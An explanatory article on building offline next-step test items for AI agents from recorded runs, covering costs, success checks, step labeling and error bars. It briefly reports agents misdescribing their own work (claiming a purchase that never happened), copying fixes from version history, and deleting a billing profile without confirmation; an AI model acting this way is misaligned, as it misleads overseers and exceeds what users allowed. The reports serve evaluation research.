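# Offline next-step evaluation of AI agents: turning recorded task runs into single-decision test questions

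## Agents, recorded runs and two ways to test them

Offline next-step evaluation tests AI agents on recordings of earlier work. An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and reading what they return. The most direct way to test an agent is to give it a task, let it work until it finishes or fails, and check the result. In an offline next-step test, the tester takes the record of an attempt by a person or another agent, cuts it off at one step and asks a model what should come next. The model picks an option or writes a short answer without running any tools, and the tester compares the answer with the record. Developers turned to this method because full tests are slow and expensive, and because many of the models they must choose between cannot yet work as agents.

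### The loop and its record

An agent works in a loop of planning a move, acting and reading the feedback. One round of this loop is a step. A program around the model, called a scaffold or harness, passes the model's commands to the tools and returns the results.

*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one such run, on a real bug in an open-source software library. A function that should have returned a file path with forward slashes returned one with backslashes. By step 20 the agent had written a script that reproduced the bug, and at step 23 it fixed the problem by changing a single line of the source code. It kept testing for another 22 steps without changing the source again, then stopped at step 45 with a patch that resolved the task.

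The full record of such an attempt is a trajectory. Shi and colleagues write it as τ = (e₁, e₂, …, e_T), where T is the number of steps and each e_k holds the action at step k and what the agent observed afterwards. When the run ends, the benchmark's checking software assigns a score y of 1 for success or 0 for failure. For the path bug, T = 45 and y = 1.

A step's history is everything that came before it in the run. A next-step item is a test question made from the task, a history and the step that came next in the record. To make one from step 23, a tester would show a model the bug report and the first 22 steps, then ask for the next action. The recorded one-line edit would be the reference action, the answer that counts as correct. A run of 45 steps could in principle yield 45 items, but some would be much more useful than others. Any item from after step 23 would concern a bug the agent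 had already fixed.

### A full run and a single question

An end-to-end run needs a working environment. For a software task, this means a copy of the code, the right versions of its dependencies, a command line and a scaffold. The scaffold calls the model at least once per step and sends the accumulated history each time. The whole run usually produces a single result, pass or fail, and the share of runs that pass is the task success rate.

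SWE-bench Verified is the end-to-end benchmark that researchers most often compare with offline scores for coding agents. It contains 500 problems that human reviewers checked. *PACE* (2026) describes it as a subset of the original SWE-bench, chosen to make evaluation more reliable. Each problem is an issue, usually a bug report, from a real software project on the code-hosting site GitHub. The agent receives the issue and the project's code, edits the files and submits a patch. The benchmark's software then runs the project's tests. The agent resolves the issue if the tests that failed because of the bug now pass and the tests that passed before still pass. The score is the percentage of the 500 issues that the agent resolves, normally on a single attempt. It does not measure whether a maintainer of the project would accept the patch.

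An offline item is a fixed text with one answer, and the share of items a model answers correctly is its step accuracy. The main difference from a full run is that nothing follows the answer. In a live run, an edit at step 23 changes the files that the agent reads at step 24, so a mistake can spoil every later step, and an unusual choice can turn out well. In an offline item, a mistake loses one point, and a sensible action that differs from the recorded one is never carried out, so its results can't count in its favor. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, a survey by Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025), makes the same distinction. It describes offline tests as cheaper and simpler to run and maintain, but generally less accurate at showing how a system performs.

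### What full runs cost

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton University project, has published some of the most detailed accounts of what running agents costs. For the paper *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, covering nine models and nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. An agent often uses hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, on a single task. One benchmark could take weeks when the tasks ran one after another, and the project cut this to hours by spreading the work over hundreds of virtual machines. The project's website now shows a total of 26,597 runs, and the team has paused adding new models.

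The table gives the price of evaluating one agent once.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Cost of one evaluation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | $715 to $935 (three frontier models) | Shi and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Verified, small subset | 50 | median $163, maximum $1,600 | Ndzomga |
| GAIA (questions that need web search and reasoning) | 165 | median $140, maximum $2,829 | Ndzomga |
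| PaperBench (replicating machine-learning papers) | 20 | about $9,500 | Hugging Face |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 (long command-line tasks) | 77 | about $285 to $30,581 | Li and colleagues |

The figures in the first row, from June 2026, come to less than $2 per task. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, used the leaderboard's data and found a median of $3.26 per task on the smaller set, with a range from 8 cents to $32. Most of that spread comes from the choice of model and scaffold, so no single figure gives the price of an agent evaluation. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), the source of the PaperBench estimate, notes that most published prices cover only one attempt per task. Doing every run eight times would raise the leaderboard's bill from $40,000 to about $320,000.

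Longer tasks cost far more. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) gave 15 models up to three hours per task. On average, a task took 262.5 model calls, 94 minutes of waiting for the model and $48. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raised the average cost, at $397 per task, while the median model cost about $19. The scaffold resends a longer history at every step, so the third hour accounted for 51% of the spending but 21% of the solutions. At least 83% of each model's budget went to tasks it never solved. These figures use list prices without the discounts providers give for repeated text, so real bills would be lower.

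Researchers have tried to reduce the computation needed to evaluate agents with full runs. Ndzomga keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier attempts solved, which removes 44% to 70% of a benchmark and largely preserves the ranking of agents. Shi and colleagues stop a run once a small classifier predicts its outcome with high confidence, which saves 13% to 26% of the steps. Fixed questions allow much larger savings. Hugging Face reports that one large suite of ordinary language-model tests could shrink by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order, compared with a factor of 2 to 3.5 for agent benchmarks. A next-step item is a fixed question, and answering it can take as little as one model call, though the history in that call may run to tens of thousands of tokens.

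### Repeatable and local measurements

Developers also want repeatable results, which full runs often fail to provide. Hugging Face cites a drop in success on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent must succeed on all eight of eight runs. Equipment faults can also be mistaken for model faults. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) report that one model scored zero because an overloaded server was silently dropping its calls; it solved 34.7% of the tasks on a clean rerun. An offline item removes variation from the environment, but the model's own randomness and the server it runs on can still affect the result.

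Pass-or-fail scoring also gives little detail to anyone trying to improve an agent. On 30 of their tasks, Li and colleagues found an average score of 0.221 with pass-or-fail scoring and 0.653 with credit for partial progress, so many of the failed runs had done much of the work. But even partial credit doesn't identify which decision made a run fail. A next-step item tests one decision at a known point, and a set of these items can measure a model's choice of plan separately from its ability to write the command that carries out the plan.

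### Models that cannot yet act as agents

Training a language model has two broad phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, hold a conversation and use tools. Scaffolds are designed for models that have been through both phases. They send instructions in a chat format and require commands in a prescribed format, which a base model often stops following within a few steps.

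Yu and colleagues ran six base models on SWE-bench Verified, giving them only the task statement. Five resolved no issues, and the sixth, Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B-Base, resolved 20.2%. The post-trained versions of the same six models resolve between 38.8% and 80.6%, and the post-trained version of the Qwen model ranks only fourth. Yu and colleagues think the Qwen base model had probably seen more agent-style text in training, and doubt that it was better at programming. A developer who chose a base model by this test would have picked it over three models that do better after post-training, and could not have ranked the other five.

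Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) argue in *APTBench* that changing a model's core abilities after pre-training is prohibitively expensive and often works poorly, so developers need to judge their mix of training data while they can still change it. The slow alternative is to post-train every candidate model and test the result. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), that meant training on about 430,000 trajectories and then making three attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task, with up to 200 turns per attempt. That is up to 300,000 turns for one model on one benchmark.

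Ordinary tests for base models take little compute, but they do not reliably predict later performance. Qin and colleagues point to six models that scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. After post-training, the same models' scores on SWE-bench Verified spanned 30 percentage points. Yu and colleagues compared the ranking of ten base models on several coding tests with the ranking of their post-trained versions, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order and −1 the exact reverse. The correlation was −0.394 for HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, and 0.830 for a test of completing code with other files of the project in view, so some of these tests can be useful. With only ten models, though, these values are imprecise, and a developer would not have known beforehand which test to trust.

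Next-step items avoid this obstacle by supplying the part that a base model cannot produce, the history, which is taken from a successful run. The model only has to choose a letter or continue the text, and a few solved examples at the top of the prompt show it the form of the answer. Developers already use such items to test base models. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) describes using APTBench to track a small model's agent skills during pre-training.

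In 2025, Qin and colleagues called full-run tests of base models infeasible. A year later, several of the same researchers ran them successfully in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026). They rewrote the scaffold's messages as plain structured text, gave each model the opening steps of another agent's trajectory, and allowed one hint when a model repeated itself or tried to submit an empty patch. Six base models then resolved between 4% and 39% of SWE-bench Verified on a single attempt. Changing the scaffold raised one model's score from 21.9% to 33.0%. Base models can therefore complete full runs with this help, but developers still have to maintain the environments and pay for the runs, so cheaper single-decision questions remain attractive.

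### From demonstrations to question sets

Scoring a model against a recorded next step comes from imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy what people did. Researchers built datasets of human demonstrations, such as Mind2Web for websites and AndroidControl for phones. They could then test a model on recordings held back from training by comparing its next click or tap with the person's. T-Eval applied this comparison to agents that call software tools. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, it measures how close the predicted next tool call is to the expected one at each step. In October 2025, APTBench adapted the format to base models by turning successful runs from software engineering and web research into multiple-choice questions and short completions. A year later, Yu and colleagues narrowed the format to one point in each coding run, the step at which the project's tests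 first pass.

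## Collecting runs and checking that they succeeded

A next-step item takes both its history and its reference action from a recorded run. If that run failed without anyone noticing, a model may get credit for repeating a mistake. Benchmark builders therefore collect more runs than they need and keep the ones that appear to have succeeded. These checks are sometimes wrong, and even a successful run can contain steps that no agent should copy.

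### Rejection sampling

Builders usually collect successful runs by rejection sampling. They start with tasks whose outcome someone can verify, such as a question with a known answer or a bug with tests that detect it. One or more agents attempt each task several times, and the builder discards the runs that fail an automatic check of the outcome. In the last stage, human validation, people read the remaining runs and remove any that reached the right result for the wrong reason. Repeated attempts make up for unreliable agents. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts.

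Qin and colleagues followed this procedure for the web research part of APTBench. They took questions with short, definite answers from *InfoDeepSeek* (Xi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which includes only questions that passed two filters and then several stages of validation. Agents built on DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini-2.5-Flash attempted the questions in English and Chinese. The agents could query two search engines, open web pages and end the task. A language model compared each agent's answer with the verified one, and Qin and colleagues discarded runs where the two did not match. Human evaluators then checked whether the answer followed from the recorded search results and pages.

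The human check catches runs in which the model's search found nothing useful but it still answered correctly, using a fact learned in training. Comparing answers would miss these runs, and in any item made from one, the useless search would be marked as the correct step.

Qin and colleagues print one of their runs in full. The question was which agrarian university the president elected in Abkhazia in 2025 had attended. The agent's first search returned reports that Badra Gunba had won with 54.73% of the vote. Its second search, for Gunba's education, returned five results. Two named Abkhazian State University, two named the agrarian university in Saratov, and one did not mention education. The agent then ended the task. The answer follows from the record, because only the Saratov university fits the word "agrarian". But the agent never opened a page or looked into why its sources named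 different universities. An evaluator who asks only whether the answer follows from the record would pass this run, while a stricter one might object to the agent's decision to end the task at that point.

### Why one check is often too few

Suppose agents make 1,000 attempts and 200 succeed. A checker that passes 95% of the successful runs and 10% of the failed ones keeps 190 successes and 80 failures. Only about 70% of the kept runs are successes, even though the checker classified 91% of all runs correctly. There are so many false positives because most attempts failed. A second check with the same error rates would leave about 181 successes and 8 failures, raising the share of successes to about 96%.

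In general, if p is the share of attempts that succeed, s the share of good runs the checker passes and f the share of bad runs it passes, then

share of kept runs that are good = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f).

With the same single checker, the share of accepted runs that actually succeeded is 93% on tasks that agents solve 60% of the time and 33% on tasks they solve 5% of the time. False successes therefore make up a larger share of accepted runs on the hardest tasks, where good runs are already scarce.

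The 96% figure also depends on the second check making its mistakes independently of the first. If the second check accepts half of the bad runs that passed the first, 40 remain and the share of good runs is only 82%. Two language models that read the same confident closing message could easily make the same mistake. APTBench's two checks should share fewer mistakes, because the model looks at the answer and the human evaluators look at the evidence for it.

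### How often automatic checks are wrong

Some of the best evidence on success checks comes from web agents. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 runs on five sets of web tasks and had experts decide which ones succeeded. They compared the experts' verdicts with those of 12 language-model judges and with the original benchmarks' fixed rules. Precision is the share of accepted runs that succeeded (70% in the example above), and recall is the share of successful runs that the check accepts.

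No judge reached 70% precision. The best one, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%, so about three in ten of the runs it accepted had failed. Judges often accepted the agent's own account of its work. In one run, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent stopped after putting the cereal in the cart, but the judge marked the cereal as bought. In another, the agent opened the second product in the first row of a page but described it as the one in the second row, and the judge accepted that description.

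The fixed rules had a higher precision, 83.8%, but a recall of only 55.9%. One rule required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the same park. The expert verdicts are also imperfect. A second expert reviewed one agent's runs on one of the five task sets and agreed with the first expert on 89.3% of them.

These judges date from early 2025, and later models can be stricter. In *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), a judge built on OpenAI's o4-mini had a precision of 81.2% and a recall of 58.0% on WebArena, a set of tasks on self-hosted websites. On WorkArena++, a set of multi-step office tasks, its precision was 90.0% and its recall 17.3%. A builder might accept low recall in exchange for higher precision, since discarding a good run only means another attempt, while keeping a bad run puts wrong answers into the test. But a strict check can also discard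 good runs unevenly. For example, a rule that requires an exact phrase penalizes agents that answer in full sentences.

Software tests have a different weakness. They detect only the faults that someone thought to test for, so a patch can pass them and still break something else. An agent can also pass them by a method that no one would want to teach or evaluate. For this reason, NVIDIA's *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* removed training runs in which the agent had found the solution in the project's version history or on the internet. The patches from such runs may be correct, but the steps show an agent looking up the answer.

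### What is known about APTBench's checks

Outsiders cannot repeat this arithmetic for APTBench because Qin and colleagues do not report how many runs their agents produced or how many each stage rejected. They also do not report how many people read each run or how often two readers agreed. They say that people also validated the finished questions, including the multiple-choice questions and their wrong options, but give no rejection rates for that stage.

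These numbers would help a reader judge the test. If the human evaluators rejected 2% of the runs that reached them, either the automatic check worked well or the evaluators were lenient, and an agreement rate would help tell which. If they rejected 30%, the automatic check let through many bad runs, and the evaluators probably missed some of them too.

The web-research runs are also only one of APTBench's sources. The table groups its 5,982 questions by the material behind them.

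| Material | Evidence that it is correct | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Web-research runs by two agents | A model compares answers, then people check the run | 1,381 |
| Coding runs from SWE-smith | The run resolved the issue | 484 |
| README files | The project's own instructions | 1,521 |
| GitHub threads about setup problems | Users' likes and a model's judgment | 147 |
| Bug reports and fixes from SWE-bench Lite | The benchmark's reference fix or test | 1,575 |
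| Reports by commercial research agents | The agents' general performance | 576 |
| Plans from Researchy Questions | The dataset's standard plan | 298 |

Only the first two rows, which supply 31% of the questions, come from step-by-step records of agents at work. For the coding runs, Qin and colleagues took published trajectories from SWE-smith, a project that produces training data for coding agents, and kept those in which the agent had resolved the issue. They say in general terms that people validated the agent runs, but they don't mention anyone reading the coding runs when they describe that part in detail.

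Qin and colleagues collected 489 READMEs, the files that tell users how to install and run software, from machine-learning research projects. They treated each one as the run of a person following its instructions and used a language model to extract the steps and commands. The paper describes no attempt to carry them out, so an outdated instruction could become a reference action. The READMEs also contain no feedback from a computer, unlike the record of an agent that reads each result before choosing its next move.

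The GitHub threads come from the same projects and describe problems that users ran into. Qin and colleagues kept the 640 closed threads that had more than three responses and at least one answer that other users had liked. They narrowed these to the 147 about setting up the software, and had a language model decide whether the users had solved the problem.

Commercial products such as Claude Deep Research and Doubao Deep Research return a finished report without showing the searches or other steps behind it. Questions made from these reports ask a model to pick the best of several reports, or to pick the statements that a web page supports. These questions can test whether a model recognizes good work, but not whether it would have chosen the right search halfway through.

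### Poor steps in successful runs

A run with a correct outcome can still contain incorrect steps. For example, the agent that fixed the file-path bug kept testing long after the fix. An agent can also misread one page and find the answer on the next, or make an error that doesn't affect the result.

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this is. Five models attempted 200 tasks, producing 1,000 runs, and experts labeled all 8,509 steps. They gave a step +1 if it was correct and advanced the task, 0 if it was reasonable but made little difference, and −1 if it was wrong or harmful. After an error, they also gave −1 to every later step that depended on it, until the agent corrected the mistake or moved on to an unrelated part of the task.

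The tasks came from four existing benchmarks. HotpotQA contains questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, GAIA requires web research, BFCL tests the use of software tools over several turns, and τ²-bench simulates customer service.

| Task set | Wrong steps in successful runs | Correct steps in failed runs | Average steps in successful runs | Average steps in failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
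| HotpotQA | 14.0% | 25.5% | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| GAIA | 12.4% | 27.1% | 4.0 | 7.8 |
| BFCL | 3.8% | 64.3% | 11.5 | 9.6 |
| τ²-bench | 8.0% | 47.3% | 12.6 | 15.8 |

At these rates, a successful customer-service run contains about one wrong step on average. Turning every step of such runs into an item would give roughly one item in twelve a wrong reference action, even with a perfect success check. Part of this error rate comes from the rule about dependent steps, because a single early error can produce several −1 labels in a row.

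Some poor steps do not change the outcome. *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) points out that an agent can reach the correct final state by an unsafe path. According to the paper, for example, an agent told to delete a billing profile should ask for confirmation first. If it deletes the profile without asking, the account ends up in the same state, so a check of that state alone would accept the run.

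### What the filter removes

Keeping only successful runs also changes which situations the test covers. If an agent makes eight attempts at a task it solves 80% of the time, it produces 6.4 successful runs on average. Eight attempts at a task it solves 2% of the time produce an average of 0.16, and the task has an 85% chance of producing none and dropping out of the collection. More attempts or a stronger agent would recover some hard tasks but cost more. Limiting the number of runs kept per task would prevent easy tasks from dominating.

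Successful runs also tend to be shorter. In Fan and colleagues' data, failed runs were longer than successful ones in three of the four task sets, and about twice as long in the two that involve looking up information. The exception was BFCL, which ends a round as soon as the model produces something other than a tool call.

APTBench's web-research runs also seem to be short. Qin and colleagues made a planning question from every step of each run and a final-answer question from the whole run. This left them with 1,031 planning questions and 350 final-answer questions, or about three to one. Unless validation removed many more planning questions than final-answer ones, a typical run had around three steps, like the one about Abkhazia. Questions from such short runs are little evidence of how a model would choose its fortieth search.

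Discarding failed runs also removes some chances to test whether an agent can recover from mistakes. A run in which the agent repairs its mistake can pass the filter, and the repair can become a useful item, but if the agent fails to repair it, the whole run is dropped, including the moment when a better agent might have noticed the problem. The remaining histories therefore contain fewer and milder mistakes than an agent is likely to meet in its own work. Cleaning can widen this gap. The NVIDIA filter, for example, also removed runs in which the agent kept inspecting files in a loop. Removing them makes sense for training data, but a test without such histories can't measure whether a model would break out of the loop.

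Builders can limit some of these effects. In *Agent-Editing World Model*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) selected successful search runs to train an agent, controlling the mix of run lengths to avoid keeping "only short, easy successes". Builders can also use the steps before the first error in a failed run. On τ²-bench, that error tends to come late, so many failed runs begin with a stretch of good decisions. But someone has to check the steps one by one to find where that stretch ends.

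### Checking single steps

Fan and colleagues relied on people for this. Their annotators had at least an undergraduate degree in computer science and a year of experience with language models, and had to pass a test first. Two of them labeled each run independently, agreeing on 89.1% of steps, and then settled their differences by discussion. Since most steps fall into one or two categories, two people labeling at random in the same proportions would agree on about half. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.767 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement.

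The annotators could see official solutions and labels suggested by three language models, which might have swayed them. To test this, a separate group relabeled 100 of the runs without the models' suggestions, and 84.06% of their labels matched the originals. Fan and colleagues conclude that the suggestions mostly made the work easier. But trained people still disagreed on about one step in six, so the suggestions may have influenced some labels.

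Language models cost less than human annotators but are less accurate. Of the 20 models that Fan and colleagues tested, the best matched the human label on 81.6% of steps and correctly identified the first error, or its absence, in 65.8% of runs. The two models whose mistakes they examined in detail tended to label incorrect steps as correct. A builder who used such a model to remove bad steps from successful runs would miss some of them.

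Sun and colleagues tried to make automatic labels more reliable by requiring agreement. Their Action Judge benchmark contains 3,000 decisions, split equally among web search, command-line work and software engineering. The runs came from two models, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For search and command-line tasks, Sun and colleagues kept only runs that solved the task. For software engineering, where the agent had to build a whole code repository, they kept any run that scored above 0.8.

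DeepSeek-V4-Pro then labeled each step three times, each time choosing critical, exploratory or noisy. A critical step closes an important gap on the way to the solution, an exploratory step usefully reduces uncertainty, and a noisy step contributes little or leads in the wrong direction. Sun and colleagues kept a step only if all three labels agreed. They had a second model, GPT-5.6-Sol, review each remaining example, and sampled the final set for variety. In that set, 45.5% of steps are noisy, but this proportion results from the sampling and does not measure how often successful agents waste a step.

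Three matching labels from one model show that it is consistent, but a model that mislabels a certain kind of step may do so all three times. The second model's review offers some protection against this, though Sun and colleagues describe no human check of the labels. Requiring agreement also removes borderline decisions.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro assigned the labels after seeing the whole run, including what happened after each step. When Sun and colleagues gave it only the history and the proposed action, it matched the benchmark's labels 60.8% of the time. Answering "noisy" every time would have scored 45.5%. A model that sees the whole run can tell that a sensible search found nothing, or that a doubtful guess turned out to be right, but a model answering a next-step item has only the history. If a builder selects reference actions by how well they turned out, some items will have a correct answer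 that even a very capable model could not have identified from the history.

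## Cutting a run into single decisions

A test builder with a set of checked runs still has to decide where to cut them, what to ask at each cut and how much of the history to show. Two tests built from the same runs can measure quite different abilities, depending on these choices.

### The cut

Each step of a run contains a plan pₖ, an action aₖ and the feedback oₖ that the action produced. Cutting a run of T steps after step t, where t can be anything from 0 to T − 1, leaves the history

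hₜ = ((p₁, a₁, o₁), …, (pₜ, aₜ, oₜ)).

In a next-step item, the model is given the task and the history hₜ and must produce the next plan pₜ₊₁, the next action aₜ₊₁, or both. The item leaves out the feedback oₜ₊₁, which would often reveal the action. At t = 0 the history is empty, so the model is given only the task.

Models often see an edited version of the history hₜ. Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, write this version as φ(hₜ), where φ converts the record to fit the model's input. For example, φ might drop old screenshots or remove the earlier agent's reasoning.

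From the three-step run about the agrarian university attended by Abkhazia's president, Qin and colleagues get three planning items.

| Steps shown | What the model sees | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The question alone | Search for the president elected in 2025 and their education |
| 1 | The question and a search whose results name Badra Gunba | Search for "Badra Gunba university education" |
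| 2 | The question and both searches, whose results name two universities | End the task |

With no history, the model only has to break the question down. The recorded agent searched for the president and the university together, but looking up the election result first would have been just as sensible. After one search, the best move depends on the feedback, which supplies the name to search for. After two searches, the model has to judge whether it has enough evidence. The reference answer is to stop, so a model that instead opens a page to find out why the sources disagree gets no credit.

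For the final-answer item, the model reads all three steps and completes the answer, "Saratov State Agrarian University".

### What to ask

APTBench divides its questions into planning, action and atomic abilities. Planning covers the overall plan for a task and the next plan within a run. Action covers the next command and finished products, such as an answer or a report. Atomic abilities are narrower skills needed for a particular kind of work, such as finding the faulty lines in a file.

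| Ability | What the model has to choose or write | Questions | Next step of an agent's run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Next plan in web research | 1,031 | Yes |
| Planning | Next plan in a bug fix | 243 | Yes |
| Planning | Overall plan for setting up software | 437 | No |
| Planning | Overall plan for a research report | 298 | No |
| Action | Next command in a bug fix | 241 | Yes |
| Action | Next command in setting up software | 1,084 | No, the next command in a README |
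| Action | Final answer in web research | 350 | No, the model sees the whole run |
| Action | Best of several reports | 214 | No |
| Atomic | Faulty code, correct fix or correct test | 1,575 | No |
| Atomic | Solution to a setup error | 147 | No |
| Atomic | Statements that a web page supports | 362 | No |

Only about a quarter of the questions (1,515 of 5,982) ask for the next step of a recorded agent run. Counting setup commands as next-step questions would raise the share to 43%. The rest are not made by stopping a run partway through. For example, questions about the overall setup plan give the model a project's folder structure and import statements before any work has begun. Questions about locating a bug give it the bug report and the files that contain the error, but no record of how anyone found those files.

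These questions can still be informative, since an agent that can't recognize faulty code will struggle to fix it. But they make APTBench's overall scores hard to interpret as measures of next-step decisions. The software engineering score is a plain average of eight results, only two of which come from cut agent runs. For web research, it is two of eleven. *Youtu-LLM* describes a later version that goes further in this direction by adding tasks in mathematics and general tool use.

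*T-Eval* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2023) stayed closer to the single step and divided it into smaller parts. The researchers collected 15 tools for areas such as travel and finance, and used language models to write requests that needed several of them. Three GPT-3.5 agents then worked out solutions, with one planning, one calling the tools and one reviewing the responses. People checked the 1,500 pairs of requests and solutions in two rounds and kept 553 (37%). The researchers then made 23,305 test cases from these solutions, which contain 5.8 tool calls on average.

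| Sub-skill | What the model has to produce | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The whole sequence of tool calls | 553 |
| Reason | The next thought | 6,426 |
| Retrieve | The next tool to call | 6,426 |
| Understand | The parameters for the next call | 6,753 |
| Instruct | A correctly formatted call, given the tool and parameters | 2,660 |
| Review | A judgment of whether a call achieved its goal | 487 |

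Reason, Retrieve and Understand all concern the next step, and together they make up 84% of the cases. Separate scores help show where a model has trouble. For example, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were almost equal at choosing parameters in JSON (88.1 and 88.3), but at reviewing a tool's response, GPT-3.5 scored 75.6 and GPT-4 scored 94.5.

APTBench's web-research items combine the plan and the tool call in each option because Qin and colleagues think the plan largely determines the call. A wrong answer alone therefore doesn't show whether the model misjudged what to do or missed a mistake in the call. T-Eval can separate these problems, but some of its cases give the model the earlier part of the step. A model that writes a perfect call from a given thought may not have produced that thought itself, so T-Eval's sub-skill scores don't show how often it would get a whole step right.

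### How much of the record to show

Recorded agents often write out their reasoning before they act. Keeping this reasoning in the history shows the model what the earlier agent had concluded, but it can also reveal the answer. For example, an agent that writes "I'll change this function and then rerun the script" has stated its next two actions.

The recorded agent's reasoning at the step under test is the most obvious clue to the answer. *AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests how agents handle risky situations, removes it by moving the cut back from the recorded action, past all the agent's thoughts and actions, to the nearest earlier message from the user or the environment. The model under test then has to reason for itself from that point. Also deleting the agent's reasoning from every earlier step would remove more clues, but could leave the model with a list of actions whose purpose it has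 to guess. Either way, as Qu and colleagues note, the history is off-policy, meaning the model under test did not produce it.

Long histories may also not fit into a model's input. APTBench's next-step questions about bug fixes run from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. When a question is too long for a model, Qin and colleagues truncate it "from the head and tail part". The head of the prompt holds solved examples, and the tail holds the latest feedback, any answer options and the cue to answer. Cutting off the tail would make the question unusable, so the phrase may mean that they keep both ends and drop the middle. Either way, a model with a small input limit gets a different question from a model with a large one, so their scores are not strictly comparable.

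Tests with screenshots can shorten the history by keeping only the text. The *T2T Technical Report* (2026) uses AgentNetBench, a set of recorded desktop tasks, to evaluate models that operate a computer through its screen. At each step, the model receives one screenshot and a written list of the earlier actions. This keeps the input small, but the model cannot look back at a number or message that appeared on an earlier screen.

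A builder can test whether items depend on their history by removing it. *EMBER-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in long physical tasks, includes such a control with 548 next-action questions. The model sees the task, the current image and four options, but no earlier video. If a model scores nearly as well without the history, the items barely measure its use of that history. The control could also identify questions that a model can answer from its training data. For instance, a model trained on news from after March 2025 might know Badra Gunba's name without reading the first search results.

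Information from after the cut can leak into an item. APTBench's setup questions show the commands run so far and a plan for the entire job, which comes from the same README as the answer. If the plan states the next step, the model only has to turn it into a command. In the example that Qin and colleagues print, the seven-step plan doesn't help much, because the correct answer is to install a package called requests, which neither the plan nor the six earlier commands mention. Bug-fix planning items take their wrong options from later steps of the same run, which shows the model some of what happens later. A summary of a long history could also leak later information if its writer had read the whole run.

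The position of a cut can reveal how much of the run remains. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) advises against cutting runs at a fraction of their length, such as halfway, because nobody knows the final length while an agent is still working, and uses fixed turn numbers instead. For next-step items, the same reasoning rules out labels such as "step 12 of 13", which reveal that the task is nearly over.

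Cutting runs at fixed turn numbers makes it hard to compare step accuracy at different depths, because short runs drop out of the later cuts. If accuracy falls between step 5 and step 20, the model may be getting worse as the history grows, or the tasks with long runs may be harder. The paper separates these explanations by following one group of runs, all at least ten turns long, across the early cuts. A builder making this comparison could do the same.

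### Every step or only the important ones

Using every step is simple and produces many items, but common steps then dominate the average. On AgentNetBench, one model scored 63.56% overall and 0% on steps where the correct action was to end the task. After training on runs made from video tutorials, it scored 65.23% overall and 21.65% on those final steps. Failing to stop is a serious problem, but few of the benchmark's 1,208 steps test it, so the overall score barely reflects it. Long runs also count for more than short ones unless the builder averages within each run first.

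Yu and colleagues, by contrast, use only the step at which a coding run first passes the project's tests, which would be step 23 for the file-path bug. They find this step by replaying a successful run and executing the tests after every step that changes the code. No one has to judge which step mattered, but building the test questions requires a working environment.

A step chosen this way is always a code change, but runs often go wrong before the agent has changed anything. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) looked for the decisive step in failed runs, where the agent began to go wrong. Across 47 runs, the median decisive step came 28% of the way through, and in 35 of them it came at or before the agent's first edit. The agent was reading something at 81% of the decisive steps, slightly more than the 75% for all steps, and editing at only 6%. Test questions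 about successful edits would therefore miss many of the decisions on which these agents failed.

Decisive steps are also hard to identify by inspection. In the same runs, 31% of the steps that judges labeled decisive were edits, about five times the measured share. The measurements are imprecise too. When ten runs were measured again with a larger budget, the new estimate of the decisive step was within three steps of the original in only six of them. A random sample of a few steps from each run would at least include some of the early reading that tends to be missed by both judges and test results.

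### Why items from one run are not independent

Items from the same run share a task, an environment and much of their history, and each item's history contains the reference answers to all the earlier ones. A model that misinterprets the task or lacks knowledge of the software may get several items wrong for the same reason. Twelve items from one run therefore provide less evidence than twelve from separate runs, and the usual margin-of-error formula, which assumes independent items, gives too narrow a margin.

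Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to correct for this with a clustered standard error. The standard error measures how much a score would vary from one sample of questions to another. For items grouped by run, the corrected value is

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of items, sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two items, and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers every ordered pair of different items from the same run. It is positive when a model tends to get such items right or wrong together. If each run supplies m items, and any two from the same run have a correlation of ρ, the formula simplifies to approximately

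SE(clustered) ≈ SE · √(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

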